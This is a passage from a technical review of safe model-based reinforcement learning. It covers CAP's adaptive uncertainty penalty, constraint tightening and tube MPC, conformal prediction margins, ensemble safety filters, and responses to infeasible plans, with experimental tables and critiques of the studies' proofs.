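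If the limit is zero, however, J − C can never be negative, so κ can rise but never fall, even if it starts too high.

Ma and colleagues call the rule a proportional-integral controller, a standard tool of control engineering, but the printed formula has only the integral part. It sets κ to its starting value plus α times the sum of all past gaps. Their table of settings also lists the Adam optimiser for κ. Adam rescales every update, so the size of each change in κ depends less on the size of the gap than the formula implies.

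Methods that learn without a model use the same formula to adjust a weight λ on the cost itself. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* warns that such methods are sensitive to the starting value and the learning rate, and that high values can lead to low reward and low values to violations. CAP's rule also requires choosing a starting value and a learning rate. For the grid, Ma and colleagues start from a high value such as κ = 10 and halve it until at least one policy passes. For the other tasks, they list fixed starting values of 1 and 0.1.

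### No recorded violations in the gridworld

The first experiment used 100 randomly generated 8 × 8 grids. The agent could move in four directions and slipped in a random direction 20% of the time. Rewards and costs were random, and the limit on cost was 0.1, evidently an average per step. In each of the 30 rounds of a simulation, the agent collected 500 samples, updated its model and computed a new policy with linear programming, which finds the exact optimum for the model. The charge for uncertainty doesn't complicate this step, because it only changes the cost of each state-action pair.

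| Weight κ | Reward | Cost (limit 0.1) | Policies over the limit, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 (no charge) | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

All numbers are averages over the 100 grids. Without a charge for uncertainty, about a third of the policies broke the limit during training. The adaptive weight had no recorded violations and earned nearly the same reward. A fixed weight was too low on some grids, which allowed violations, and too high on others, which reduced reward.

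The experiment doesn't test the theorem, although Ma and colleagues take the result as confirmation of it. Over 30 rounds the agent collects 15,000 samples, about 59 per pair, and at that count the theorem's u is 1.16, more than the largest possible distance. Written as κ/√n, the theorem's charge would need κ ≈ 880, while the largest fixed weight in the table is 0.1. The result is evidence for the heuristic charge and its update rule on small grids.

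The count of zero violations apparently leaves out some from the first round. CAP's average reward in that round was higher than that of the best safe policy, which, according to the appendix, was because some policies violated the constraint. In the paper's description, κ also oscillates as it falls, although it can rise only after a measured cost above the limit. Either the measured costs were noisy, or a few policies exceeded the limit.

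### A running robot and a racing car

The other two tasks are closer to robotics. HalfCheetah is a simulated runner with 17 state variables and six joint commands. The cost is the runner's speed, and the limit of 152 is half the level of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, the planner's only input is an image of the track from above. Each step in which a wheel skids adds 1 to the cost, and the limit is zero.

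Ma and colleagues compared CAP with two methods that learn by trial and error without a model. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts a weight on the cost, as described above. FOCOPS first finds the best policy update that respects the constraint and then fits the policy to it. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, still ranks FOCOPS among its two strongest baselines. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so we can compare the number of violations with the number of episodes.

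| Task and method | Training steps | Reward | Cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CAP | 100,000 | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 of 100 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 1,437 | 151 | 108 of 1,000 |
| HalfCheetah, FOCOPS | 1 million | 1,591 | 160 | 203 of 1,000 |
| Car-Racing, CAP | 200,000 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93 of 200 |
| Car-Racing, PPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | −3.2 | 0.0 | 101 of 1,000 |
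| Car-Racing, FOCOPS | 1 million | 23.4 | 0.8 | 581 of 1,000 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP matched PPO-Lagrangian's reward with a tenth of the data, and 1.7% of its episodes broke the speed limit, compared with 11% for PPO-Lagrangian. But at equal data, after 100,000 steps, neither baseline had any violations, because neither had yet learned to run fast enough to exceed the limit.

On Car-Racing, CAP had 93 violations in total and FOCOPS had 581, mostly because CAP trained for less time. CAP broke the limit in 47% of its episodes and FOCOPS in 58%. After 200,000 steps, FOCOPS had 172 violations, so CAP had roughly half as many with the same amount of data. PPO-Lagrangian stopped violating the constraint because it learned to keep the car still. Some violations are unavoidable on this task, because there is no data on skidding until the car skids.

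The runs with a fixed weight show what the adaptive rule contributes:

| Weight κ | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: episodes over limit | Car-Racing: reward | Car-Racing: episodes over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93 |
| 10 | −37 | 0 | 1.0 | 52 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 0 | 6.2 | 30 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 70 | 35.4 | 149 |
| 0 (no charge) | 1,588 | 80 | 26.9 | 184 |

Without the uncertainty penalty, the planner broke the speed limit in 80 of 100 episodes, even though it filtered plans by predicted cost. A high fixed weight (κ = 1) led to fewer violations than the adaptive weight on both tasks, but it reduced reward by 25% on HalfCheetah and 71% on Car-Racing. The adaptive weight is a reasonable compromise that avoids a search over weights, which would itself involve many unsafe episodes.

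On Car-Racing, raising κ from 1 to 10 increased the violations from 30 to 52. This may be because the larger uncertainty penalty makes nearly every step count as harmful. All plans would then have about the same inflated cost, and the planner could no longer rank a gentle turn above a skid.

Ma and colleagues describe CAP with κ = 0 as RCE, the method of Liu and colleagues. But CAP's formula averages the cost over the model's predictions, while RCE takes the maximum over the ensemble, so these results don't compare CAP with RCE.

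### The same method in Safety Gym

OmniSafe, a library from a Peking University group that had no part in CAP, provides an independent version of that comparison. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) say they checked its algorithms against the original papers. The library's CAP planner extends its constrained CEM planner, so comparing the two comes close to isolating the effect of the uncertainty charge and its weight. OmniSafe updates the weight after each round of training, using the measured cost per episode.

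In the benchmark described earlier, with its limit of 1 per episode, OmniSafe used five random seeds and reports:

| Planner | Reward, Point Goal 1 | Cost, Point Goal 1 | Reward, Car Goal 1 | Cost, Car Goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained CEM, no charge | 25.0 ± 0.1 | 1.9 ± 1.3 | 27.6 ± 1.2 | 1.0 ± 0.3 |
| RCE | 25.4 ± 0.3 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | 29.1 ± 1.6 | 1.0 ± 0.9 |
| CAP | 9.5 ± 8.6 | 0.6 ± 0.8 | 23.3 ± 6.3 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
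| SafeLOOP | 22.9 ± 0.7 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 22.1 ± 0.3 | 0.2 ± 0.2 |

CAP is the only one of the first three planners whose average cost stays below the limit on both tasks. On Car Goal 1, adding the uncertainty penalty halves the cost and lowers the reward by 15%. On Point Goal 1, it lowers the reward by 62% and the cost by about the same proportion. The cost per unit of reward barely changes on that task, so much of the drop in cost may come from the robot reaching fewer goals.

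The large spread in CAP's reward suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the random seed. SafeLOOP, which combines planning with a learned estimate of what happens beyond the planning horizon, had far lower costs on this task and kept most of the reward, so safety did not require a large loss of reward.

The original paper has no results for these tasks, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the method or the reimplementation caused the poor result on Point Goal 1. The settings may also suit the task badly. With a cost limit as low as 1, an uncertainty penalty that is slightly too high can push every plan over the limit. The robot then takes the plan with the lowest inflated cost, which may be to stay where the model is most certain. Other methods combine a pessimistic cost with a prior policy already known to be safe, which gives the robot a better fallback when no plan meets the limit.

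## Tightening the constraint by a measured margin

CAP adds a margin for uncertainty to a plan's predicted cost, but a planner can get the same effect by lowering the limit. If the limit is 10 and the prediction may be too low by 2, requiring the predicted cost plus 2 to stay within 10 is the same as requiring the predicted cost to stay within 8.

The two approaches differ when the allowance for model error varies between plans. CAP computes a separate penalty for each plan, which is equivalent to giving each plan its own limit, with higher limits for plans through familiar states. Methods that tighten the constraint often fix the margin before planning and apply it to every plan. This simplifies planning but does not favor plans through familiar states.

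Tightening can also work where adding a penalty to the total cost does not, such as when the cost limit is zero. An engineer can then enlarge each hazard on the planner's map by, say, 10 cm, and reject plans that enter the enlarged hazard. Robust MPC, which allows for disturbances and model error, commonly applies such margins to positions, speeds or temperatures at each step of the plan.

### How feedback limits the margin

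Suppose a machine's position x changes according to

x(t+1) = 1.1·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the command and w is a disturbance of at most 0.05 in either direction. The planner leaves out the disturbance. It chooses commands v and predicts positions z with

z(t+1) = 1.1·z(t) + v(t).

If the machine executes the planned commands unchanged, then u = v. Subtracting the two equations gives the error e = x − z:

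e(t+1) = 1.1·e(t) + w(t).

In the worst case, the error grows as in the earlier bound on rollout errors, with L = 1.1 and ε = 0.05, so the margin needed after T steps is

m(T) = 0.05 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1^(T−1)).

After eight steps, m is 0.57. If x must stay below 1, the planned position at step 8 must stay below 0.43.

Now let the machine correct its course. At each step it measures how far it is from the plan and executes u = v − 0.6·(x − z). The error then follows

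e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) + w(t),

and the margin can never exceed 0.05/(1 − 0.5) = 0.1, however long the plan is.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin without feedback | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Margin with feedback | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.088 | 0.094 | 0.098 | 0.0996 |

The corrections can be as large as 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so if commands must stay between −0.5 and 0.5, the planner must keep its own commands between −0.44 and 0.44 to leave room for them.

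An MPC planner replans after every step, which also corrects errors. But if it computes its margins as though the machine will execute all eight commands without correction, it still has to leave a margin of 0.57 at step 8. Including the feedback in the calculation lets the planner account for later corrections.

### The tube around a plan

If we draw the planned positions over time and mark the margin on both sides, we get a band that must contain the real positions. Control engineers call it a tube. With several state variables, the tube is a series of boxes, balls or ellipsoids around the planned states. The planner looks for a plan whose whole tube fits inside the constraints, so the real machine satisfies them wherever it is in the tube.

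Engineers can also set the tube's width from data. *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2025) does this for linear systems whose parameters drift over time. The controller generates many possible sequences of disturbances and parameter changes. A Gaussian process predicts which would destabilise the system most, and the controller simulates only those. For each state variable and each step of the plan, the largest simulated error becomes the learned part of the margin. The other part rises or falls with the violations observed during operation.

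Li aims to guarantee that the long-run average share of steps that violate a constraint does not exceed a chosen level. With a level of 5%, 500 violations in 10,000 steps are acceptable even if they all happen in a row. In simulations of a DC-DC converter, a circuit that changes one voltage into another, Li reports that the method met the target level at a lower average cost than other robust and stochastic controllers.

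One lemma behind the method states that the learned range will probably cover new disturbances too, but its proof has a gap. The proof works only if every disturbance outside that range has a higher danger score than all the simulated ones, and the inequalities show only that such a disturbance scores higher than some fraction of them. Two signs in the printed formulas are also wrong. The update rule shrinks the margin after a violation, although the text describes the opposite, and a variable meant to relax the constraints when no plan satisfies them makes them stricter.

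### Why neural networks make tubes difficult

The example needed a bound on the disturbance, a growth factor and a feedback rule that reduces the factor. With a neural network, the engineer starts with none of these. The disturbance now includes the network's error, which training does not bound. The feedback rule has to shrink errors in every state the machine may visit, but the predicted effect of a command can differ between states.

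The growth factor L is also called a Lipschitz constant. An engineer can often prove an upper bound on it, but the bound is usually far above the actual growth. If the true factor in the example were 1.1 but the engineer could prove only a bound of 1.5, the margin after eight steps would be 2.5 instead of 0.57.

Xu, Zhi and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differentiable Predictive Control with Probabilistic Constraint-Satisfaction Guarantees for Building Demand Response*, point out another problem with networks that read a history of measurements. Their building model reads the last ten. At each step, the newest measurement enters the history and most of the others move back one place, so any error in them stays the same size. With the usual way of measuring distance, L is therefore at least 1, and the margin grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

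A planner can use the model's own uncertainty at each step, instead of a single worst-case L, and calculate how it spreads along the plan. A Gaussian process can provide that uncertainty with a proven bound when its assumptions hold, while an ensemble provides only an estimate. Alternatively, the planner can skip the calculation and use measured errors of whole rollouts.

### A safety filter built on an ensemble

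A predictive safety filter uses a tube to check actions proposed by another program, often a policy that is still learning. The filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed one, keeps the tube within the constraints, and ends in a terminal set, a region where a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The machine then executes the first action of that sequence. If the proposed action passes, the filter leaves it unchanged.

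Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, built such a filter, UPSi, for an ensemble of probabilistic networks. With a single state variable, their formula for the tube's half-width m reduces to

m(t+1) = |F(t)|·m(t) + n(t) + h(t).

F(t) is the growth factor near the planned state, including any feedback, and corresponds to the 1.1 or 0.5 in the example. UPSi calculates it from the networks' slopes, so it can differ from step to step. n(t) is the largest noise the networks allow for, and h(t) bounds the error from treating a curved function as a straight line.

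Disagreement between the networks doesn't widen the tube. UPSi instead keeps the tube where disagreement is small compared with the predicted noise. For one state variable, the test is

noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement variance) ≥ ξ,

with ξ set to 0.7 or 0.9 in the experiments. If the networks predict 3 cm of noise and their means have a spread of 1 cm, the ratio is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. With the same spread and only 0.3 cm of noise, it is 0.08.

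The guarantee is the strictest of the four. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the machine can reach at every step of the plan, with no allowance for failures. With further assumptions about the terminal set and later tubes, they prove that the filter will always find a safe plan, so the machine never violates a constraint. But the proof assumes that the noise is bounded, that the networks never underestimate it, and that their prediction is unbiased wherever the certainty test passes. The last assumption rules out the shared errors that ensembles often have. The engineer also has to know how quickly the slopes and the noise change from state to state.

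On a simulated cart with a pole, where the researchers knew these constants, the tube contained the states reached in 100,000 simulated runs. For the main benchmarks, they left out h(t) and the feedback, and applied the certainty test only to the planned states instead of the whole tube. They acknowledge that this breaks the formal guarantees. They also tuned the tube's width. For a simulated drone, the best width corresponded to a region containing only 40% of the predicted distribution.

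UPSi still led to fewer violations during learning than XMPSC, an earlier filter that uses an ensemble but has no certainty test. The gap was larger for the cart and the drone than for a simple pendulum, and reward was similar with both filters on all three.

| | Pendulum | Cart with pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps without a safe plan, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Steps without a safe plan, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
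| Actions changed in evaluation, UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| Actions changed in evaluation, XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |

The ranges cover eight random seeds. UPSi changed more of the policy's actions, though a change can be tiny. Its slowness is a bigger obstacle to practical use. On the drone, searching for a plan took 10 to 26 seconds, which is far too long during flight.

### A margin from 99 measured errors

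Conformal prediction replaces the calculation with a count. An engineer runs the finished model on data it was not trained on and records how far each prediction is from what happened. With n recorded errors and an acceptable failure rate α, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For 99 errors and a failure rate of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error.

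This works because the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the 99 recorded ones, provided all 100 arise in the same way. It exceeds the margin only if it is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5%. This holds even if the errors are not normally distributed. It also holds if the model is bad, because its large errors produce a large margin.

The method needs enough data for the chosen failure rate. With 99 recorded errors, a failure rate of 1% gives k = 99, so the margin is the largest error. With 98 errors, k is still 99, but there is no 99th error, so the margin is infinite.

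The 95% is also an average over all the sets of 99 errors the engineer might have recorded. For one particular set, the true figure varies with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so 92% or 97% would not be unusual. The margin does not limit how large the other 5% of errors can be. If the 95th smallest error is 12 cm, the margin is 12 cm whether the largest error is 13 cm or 2 m.

Finally, if the margin at each step holds with 95% probability, the chance that at least one error exceeds its margin during an eight-step plan can be as high as 8 × 5% = 40%. To keep that chance to at most 5%, an engineer can allow each step a failure rate of 0.625%, which requires at least 159 recorded rollouts. Alternatively, the engineer can record only the largest error in each rollout and compute one margin from those errors.

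### How acting on the margin can break the guarantee

The counting argument assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for independent errors from the same distribution, but generally not for errors from neighbouring steps of one episode.

A planner can violate the assumption just by using the margin. Suppose a careful human driver recorded the calibration data at low speed, where the model's errors are small. The planner gets a small margin, drives faster and closer to the hazards than the human did, and encounters larger errors than any in the recordings. A large margin can also violate the assumption if it forces the robot to detour through places where nobody collected data. The search makes large errors more likely because it favours plans whose cost the model underestimates.

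Recording new errors under the new behaviour leads to a new margin, which changes the behaviour again. One way to avoid this loop is to choose a margin large enough for any plan the planner might pick.

### One margin for every feasible plan

Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) take this approach in *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*. Each of their data points is a whole planning problem, consisting of a map with obstacles, a starting point and a goal.

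1. Draw 100 planning problems at random.
2. For each problem, find plans that reach the goal safely according to the model.
3. Execute these plans on the real system and record the largest distance between predicted and real states, over all steps and all plans. This gives one number per problem.
4. Compute the conformal margin from the 100 numbers. For a success rate of 90%, it is the 91st smallest.
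5. For a new problem, enlarge the obstacles and shrink the goal by this margin, then use any planner to solve the problem in the model.

Any plan that solves the stricter problem also solves the original one in the model, so it is among the plans whose worst error step 3 should measure. The guarantee therefore holds however extensively the planner searches. It gives the system a probability of at least 90% of both avoiding the obstacles at every step and ending in the goal.

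This probability is an average over planning problems, so plans could succeed on nearly all open maps and fail on most cluttered ones. The average also includes problems for which the planner finds no plan. If the planner solves only half of the problems, up to 20% of the plans it finds could fail.

Nobody can execute every feasible plan, so Natraj and colleagues used ten per problem. They generated these with the same type of random search that later solved the stricter problem. A planner that optimises its plans more aggressively could find one with a larger error than any of the ten.

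The experiments used maps of 25 by 25 units with five circular obstacles. In one experiment, a simulated car drove 5–20% slower than its model predicted. In the other, the model was a neural network trained on a simulated quadrotor without noise, and the test added random disturbances. For each system, the researchers drew 100 new problems and tried target success rates from 30% to 90%. The share of successful plans exceeded the target every time. For the quadrotor, it rose from about 80% at the lowest target to 100% at the highest, compared with about 55% for plans without a margin. These shares exclude problems for which the planner found no plan, which became more common as the target rose.

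### Stage-by-stage margins for heating a building

The building in the study by Xu and colleagues is a simulated four-storey apartment block in Spain. A controller sets four thermostats every 15 minutes, trying to keep eight zones between 19 and 24 °C while buying electricity when it is cheap. The margins come from recorded thermostat settings. The researchers rolled out the model for an hour, noted the largest error in any zone after each 15-minute step, and computed a separate conformal margin for each step with a failure rate of 1%. For the MPC planner, this left the following ranges:

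| Time ahead | Margin | Range for the planned temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.12 °C | 20.1–22.9 °C |
| 30 minutes | 1.63 °C | 20.6–22.4 °C |
| 45 minutes | 2.04 °C | 21.0–22.0 °C |
| 60 minutes | 2.35 °C | 21.4–21.6 °C |

Two other controllers were neural networks that choose the settings directly. For the conventional one, the researchers trained the building model first and then trained the controller on it. For the other, they trained both together. They chose settings to push temperatures close to the limits and tested each controller, with and without margins, on one cold January week. Violations are measured in degree-hours, so 2 °C outside the limits for three hours counts as 6.

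| Controller | Violations without margins | Violations with margins | Increase in electricity bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 15.3 | 0.09 | 2.9% |
| Conventional network | 55.4 | 0 | 25.4% |
| Jointly trained network | 277.1 | 0 | 24.6% |

The margins prevented nearly all violations but greatly increased the cost for the two networks. The MPC planner could exceed the tightened limits by incurring a penalty, which may explain both its remaining violations and its smaller increase in cost.

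The formal guarantee covers only one 15-minute step at a time, because the controller measures the temperatures again before its next action. Xu and colleagues count how often the first predicted step stays within the tightened limits in a fresh set of situations. They then subtract an allowance for the limited number of situations, and 1% for errors larger than the margin. If 95% of 1,000 situations pass, the guaranteed share with 99% confidence is 95% − 4.8% − 1% ≈ 89%.

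Across 80 jointly trained controllers, the median guarantee was 81%, which would still allow about 18 bad steps in a 96-step day. The median guarantee for the conventional controllers was 0%, partly because their margin for the first step was larger. Both figures assume that the model's errors under the new controller resemble those under the recorded thermostat settings, but the controller may choose quite different settings.

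Separate margins for each step become a problem when the controller looks further ahead. The comfortable range is 5 °C wide, so a margin above 2.5 °C at each end leaves no temperature for the plan to aim for. With a horizon of one hour, 95% of the jointly trained models left some room at every step. This fell to 44% at an hour and a half and 5% at two hours. Penalising multi-step errors more heavily during training raised the number of usable models at an hour and a half from 0 to 14 out of 16. An earlier conformal method by Chee and colleagues avoids the problem by using the same margin at every step, but that margin doesn't grow with the error.

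## What to do when no plan passes

With a two-hour horizon, most jointly trained building models needed margins so wide that no temperature was allowed, yet the controller would still have had to set the thermostats. Engineers call this infeasibility, and any planner can run into it if its test is strict enough. In Younger's runs with a safety margin, nearly all violations came shortly after a plan had failed the test, so what the planner does after a failure can matter as much as the test. With a looser test, the planner finds a plan more often but also accepts more unsafe ones. The designer has to decide how strict to make the test by weighing the harm of a violation against the loss when a robot does little or nothing.

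### How caution adds up

Suppose each of five models wrongly flags a safe step as unsafe 5% of the time, and these false alarms are independent. A safe eight-step plan must pass 5 × 8 = 40 checks. It passes them all with probability 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the planner rejects about 87% of such plans.

| Models | Steps | Safe plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 34% |
| 5 | 8 | 87% |
| 5 | 20 | 99.4% |
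| 20 | 8 | 99.97% |

If false alarms were independent, five models checking eight steps would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% per check to reject only 5% of safe plans. At a rate of 5% per check, five models that always raised the same false alarms would reject 34% of safe plans, the same as one model. A real ensemble probably falls between these two cases, because its models share part of their error.

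Rejecting most safe plans does little harm if enough still pass. If there were 500 safe plans and false alarms were also independent between plans, about 64 would pass. But the false alarms aren't independent, because all plans start from the same state and many go through the same places. A false alarm about a doorway, for example, makes the planner reject every plan that uses it.

One option is to reject a plan only if at least three of the five models flag the same step. This lowers the share of rejected safe plans from 87% to about 1%, but it also misses more real dangers. If each model has an independent 50% chance of flagging a dangerous step, at least one of the five will flag it 97% of the time, but three or more will do so only 50% of the time.

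### No safe plan, or too strict a test?

When no plan passes, there may be no safe plan, the test may be so strict that it rejects a safe one, or the search may have missed one. For example, suppose braking is the safest option for the robot whose five models predict that it will stop after 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 cm.

| Distance to the hazard | Models in which braking works | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
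| 8 cm | 0 of 5 | probably no safe plan |
| 12.5 cm | 3 of 5 | undecided |
| 16 cm | 5 of 5 | braking passes |

In the middle row, a worst-case test rejects braking, although it may well be safe. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction for whole policies. It bounds the unknown set of safe policies with a pessimistic set inside it and an optimistic set that contains it. If the optimistic set is empty, no safe policy exists. If only the pessimistic set is empty, there is not yet enough data to tell whether one exists.

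An engineer can look for the cause in this order:

1. Add simple candidates such as braking, standing still, or the rest of the last accepted plan, and search for longer. If one of them passes, the search was at fault.
2. Accept a plan if at least one model predicts that it is safe. If still nothing passes, there is probably no safe plan.
3. If some plans pass this looser test, note which models reject them and at which steps. When a single model is responsible for nearly all rejections, that model needs checking first.
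4. Run the original test on recorded episodes that ended safely and were not used in training. The share it rejects estimates how often it rejects safe plans.

The second step fails if all models share an error. If the real robot stopped after 7 cm, braking would be safe in the first row too. The fourth step covers only behaviour similar to the recordings, and false alarms may be more common for other behaviour.

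### The largest set of conditions in which safety is possible

Infeasibility also undermines training a policy against the worst case. Suppose a car has to avoid a crash in every kind of weather, including a snowstorm in which it is going too fast for any driver to keep control. Every policy then gets the same worst-case score, so training on that score doesn't improve how the car drives in milder weather.

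*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) searches for the largest set of conditions (combinations of starting state, physics and hazards) in which a single policy can stay safe, and trains that policy at the same time. In a simulator without randomness, one safe run proves that safety is possible in that condition, but a crash doesn't prove it is impossible, because a better policy might have avoided the crash.

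Feasibility-Guided Exploration keeps a record of every condition in which the robot has ever stayed safe. It trains a classifier on a mixture of this record and the current policy's runs. Suppose 80% of the training examples come from the record, and a certain condition makes up the same share of both sources. An ideal classifier gives that condition a score of at least 0.8, even if the current policy always crashes there. It gives a score of 0 to any condition in which no policy can stay safe.

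The method then draws training conditions from three sources:

- the full original range,
- conditions that the classifier considers impossible, in case the policy can learn to handle them,
- conditions in the safe set where the current policy does badly.

On simulated tasks, So and colleagues report that their method achieved over 50% more coverage of difficult starting conditions than the best existing method. In one task, a hopping robot can fall through a small gap between two platforms. Once the robot could handle the rest of the course, about a third of the training runs concentrated on the gap, and it eventually learned to recover there. A robot trained with a rival method that also adjusts the training conditions did not learn to handle the gap.

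The reported safety rates cover only conditions in which at least one tested method stayed safe, so a condition in which they all failed doesn't lower any score. The method also needs a simulator without randomness, because with noise a single safe run could be luck. If the simulator is a learned model, the classifier will also learn to accept conditions that are safe only in the model.

### What each response gives up

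When no plan passes during operation, the designer has five main options.

| Response | What the robot does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Least predicted cost | takes the plan closest to passing | any assurance that the plan is safe |
| Softened constraint | balances reward against the excess over the limit | the strict limit |
| Smaller uncertainty set | repeats the search with fewer or milder models | protection against the models left out, unless new data ruled them out |
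| Fallback policy | switches to a behaviour already believed safe | reward, and progress on the task |
| Stopping | stands still or shuts down | the task, and safety if the system can't stop |

When too few plans pass, RCE and CAP both use the ones with the lowest predicted cost. The robot keeps moving, so its operator may not notice that too few plans passed unless the software reports it.

A softened constraint subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to λ times the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and the planner has found only two plans. Plan A has a predicted cost of 1.2 and a reward of 0.2, and plan B has a predicted cost of 1.4 and a reward of 0.9. Their scores are 0.2 − 0.2λ and 0.9 − 0.4λ, so the planner chooses B if λ is below 3.5 and the safer plan A if it is above.

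The form of the penalty also matters when safe plans do exist. Suppose a robot chooses its speed x, earns a reward of x, and must keep x ≤ 1. If the penalty above the limit is λ(x − 1), the best speed is 1 for any λ above 1. If the penalty is λ(x − 1)² instead, the best speed is 1 + 1/(2λ), so the robot always exceeds the limit. With λ = 10, it drives at 1.05.

With several models, the planner also needs a rule for combining the excesses. In their Gaussian process experiments, Vignola and colleagues add them up over all 30 sampled models. A plan that exceeds the limit by 0.1 in every model then has a total excess of 3, while a plan that exceeds it by 2 in one model and passes in the rest has a total of 2. If the two plans have equal reward, the planner chooses the second, even though one model predicts a much worse violation.

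The designer can shrink the uncertainty set by accepting a less cautious bound or by collecting more data, but only more data adds evidence. In the earlier route with two turns, 100 recorded turns gave a worst case of 18% per turn and 33% for the route, which would fail a limit of 25%. With a less cautious bound of 13.4% per turn, the route would just pass. But if the true probability were above the bound, the chance of getting recordings this favourable would be as much as 20%, up from 2.5%. If the robot instead recorded 1,000 turns and slid on 100 of them, the interval would reach only 12%, and the worst case for the route would be 23%, within the limit.

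Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their safety filter allows every policy that is safe in the worst case. Letting more policies through such a filter at the same limit therefore requires shrinking the set of models over which the worst case is taken. In their experiments, the reward recovered as the number of samples grew.

### Why stopping can be unsafe

A wheeled robot in an empty corridor can usually stop safely, but an aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, a two-legged robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over, and a car that halts in the fast lane may cause a crash. Even the wheeled robot needs some distance to stop, so it has to begin braking while a safe plan still exists.

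Suppose a robot moves three squares per step and can reduce its speed by at most one square per step. A hazard begins at square 6, and the planner looks two steps ahead. From square 0, it finds a plan to move three squares and then two, which passes because it ends at square 5, outside the hazard. The robot makes the first move and reaches square 3. Now even the hardest braking moves it two squares and then one, into the hazard, so no plan passes. If it had braked from the start, it would have stopped at square 3.

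A planner has recursive feasibility if, whenever it has a plan that passes, it will still have one after carrying out the first action. Planners usually achieve this by requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, as predictive safety filters do. For this robot, the terminal set can be a standstill outside the hazard. In the example, the planner would have to look three steps ahead, and only immediate braking would pass. At the next step, the rest of that plan followed by "stand still" passes again, so the planner always has a plan that passes.

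*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) generalises this to several backup policies, each of which keeps the robot safe in its own set of states. If the robot can safely reach one of these sets within a fixed time, it can remain safe indefinitely.

The argument depends on the robot arriving where the plan predicted. With model error, the test has to pass for every state the robot might reach. Retraining can also break recursive feasibility, because a plan that passed under the old ensemble may fail under the new one. Vignola and colleagues prevent this by clipping their models, so that policies that were safe across the whole range allowed by prior knowledge continue to pass, as long as the assumptions behind that range hold.

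### A fallback policy that also guides learning

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a fallback policy that is safe but performs poorly, for example one trained in a simulator with extra caution. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy act for as long as the fallback policy could still take over within the cost limit d. At each step t:

1. The new policy proposes an action a in state s.
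2. A cost estimate Q(s, a) predicts what happens if the robot takes this action once and follows the fallback policy from then on. As in CAP, every predicted step incurs an extra charge of λ times the model's uncertainty.
3. SOOPER adds the cost the robot has already incurred, which gives Φ = c_past + γᵗ Q(s, a).
4. If Φ is below d, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the fallback policy's action.

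Suppose the limit is 10 and, ignoring the discount, the robot has incurred a cost of 3. If Q is 5, the total is 8 and the robot takes the action. At the next step, the cost so far is 4 and the next proposed action has a Q of 7. The total is 11, so the fallback policy takes over. Switching now should keep the total below 10 on average, because the earlier total of 8 already included the cost of switching to the fallback policy at this step. In a single episode, noise can still leave the robot in a worse state than expected.

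Like the theorem of Vignola and colleagues, SOOPER's safety theorem assumes normally distributed noise and a known bound B. It also requires the motion, the reward and the cost to change gradually, at rates with known limits, and the fallback policy to meet the cost limit in every model that the prior knowledge allows. If the model's stated uncertainty is also correct, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ. But a cost that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, as in Safety Gym, does not change gradually. The theorem also requires a very large charge,

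λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √d_S) · β/σ,

where C̄ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a constant of the kernel, d_S is the number of state variables, β is the width of the confidence interval and σ is the size of the noise. With C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, d_S = 4, β = 2.5 and σ = 0.1, λ is about 7,400. An uncertainty of just 0.001 then adds 7.4 to the cost of a step that can really cost at most 1.

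The new policy learns mostly in simulated episodes, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over, and the new policy receives a low estimate of the reward the fallback would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can earn more by itself. When Wendl and colleagues stopped ending episodes this way on two tasks, costs remained high.

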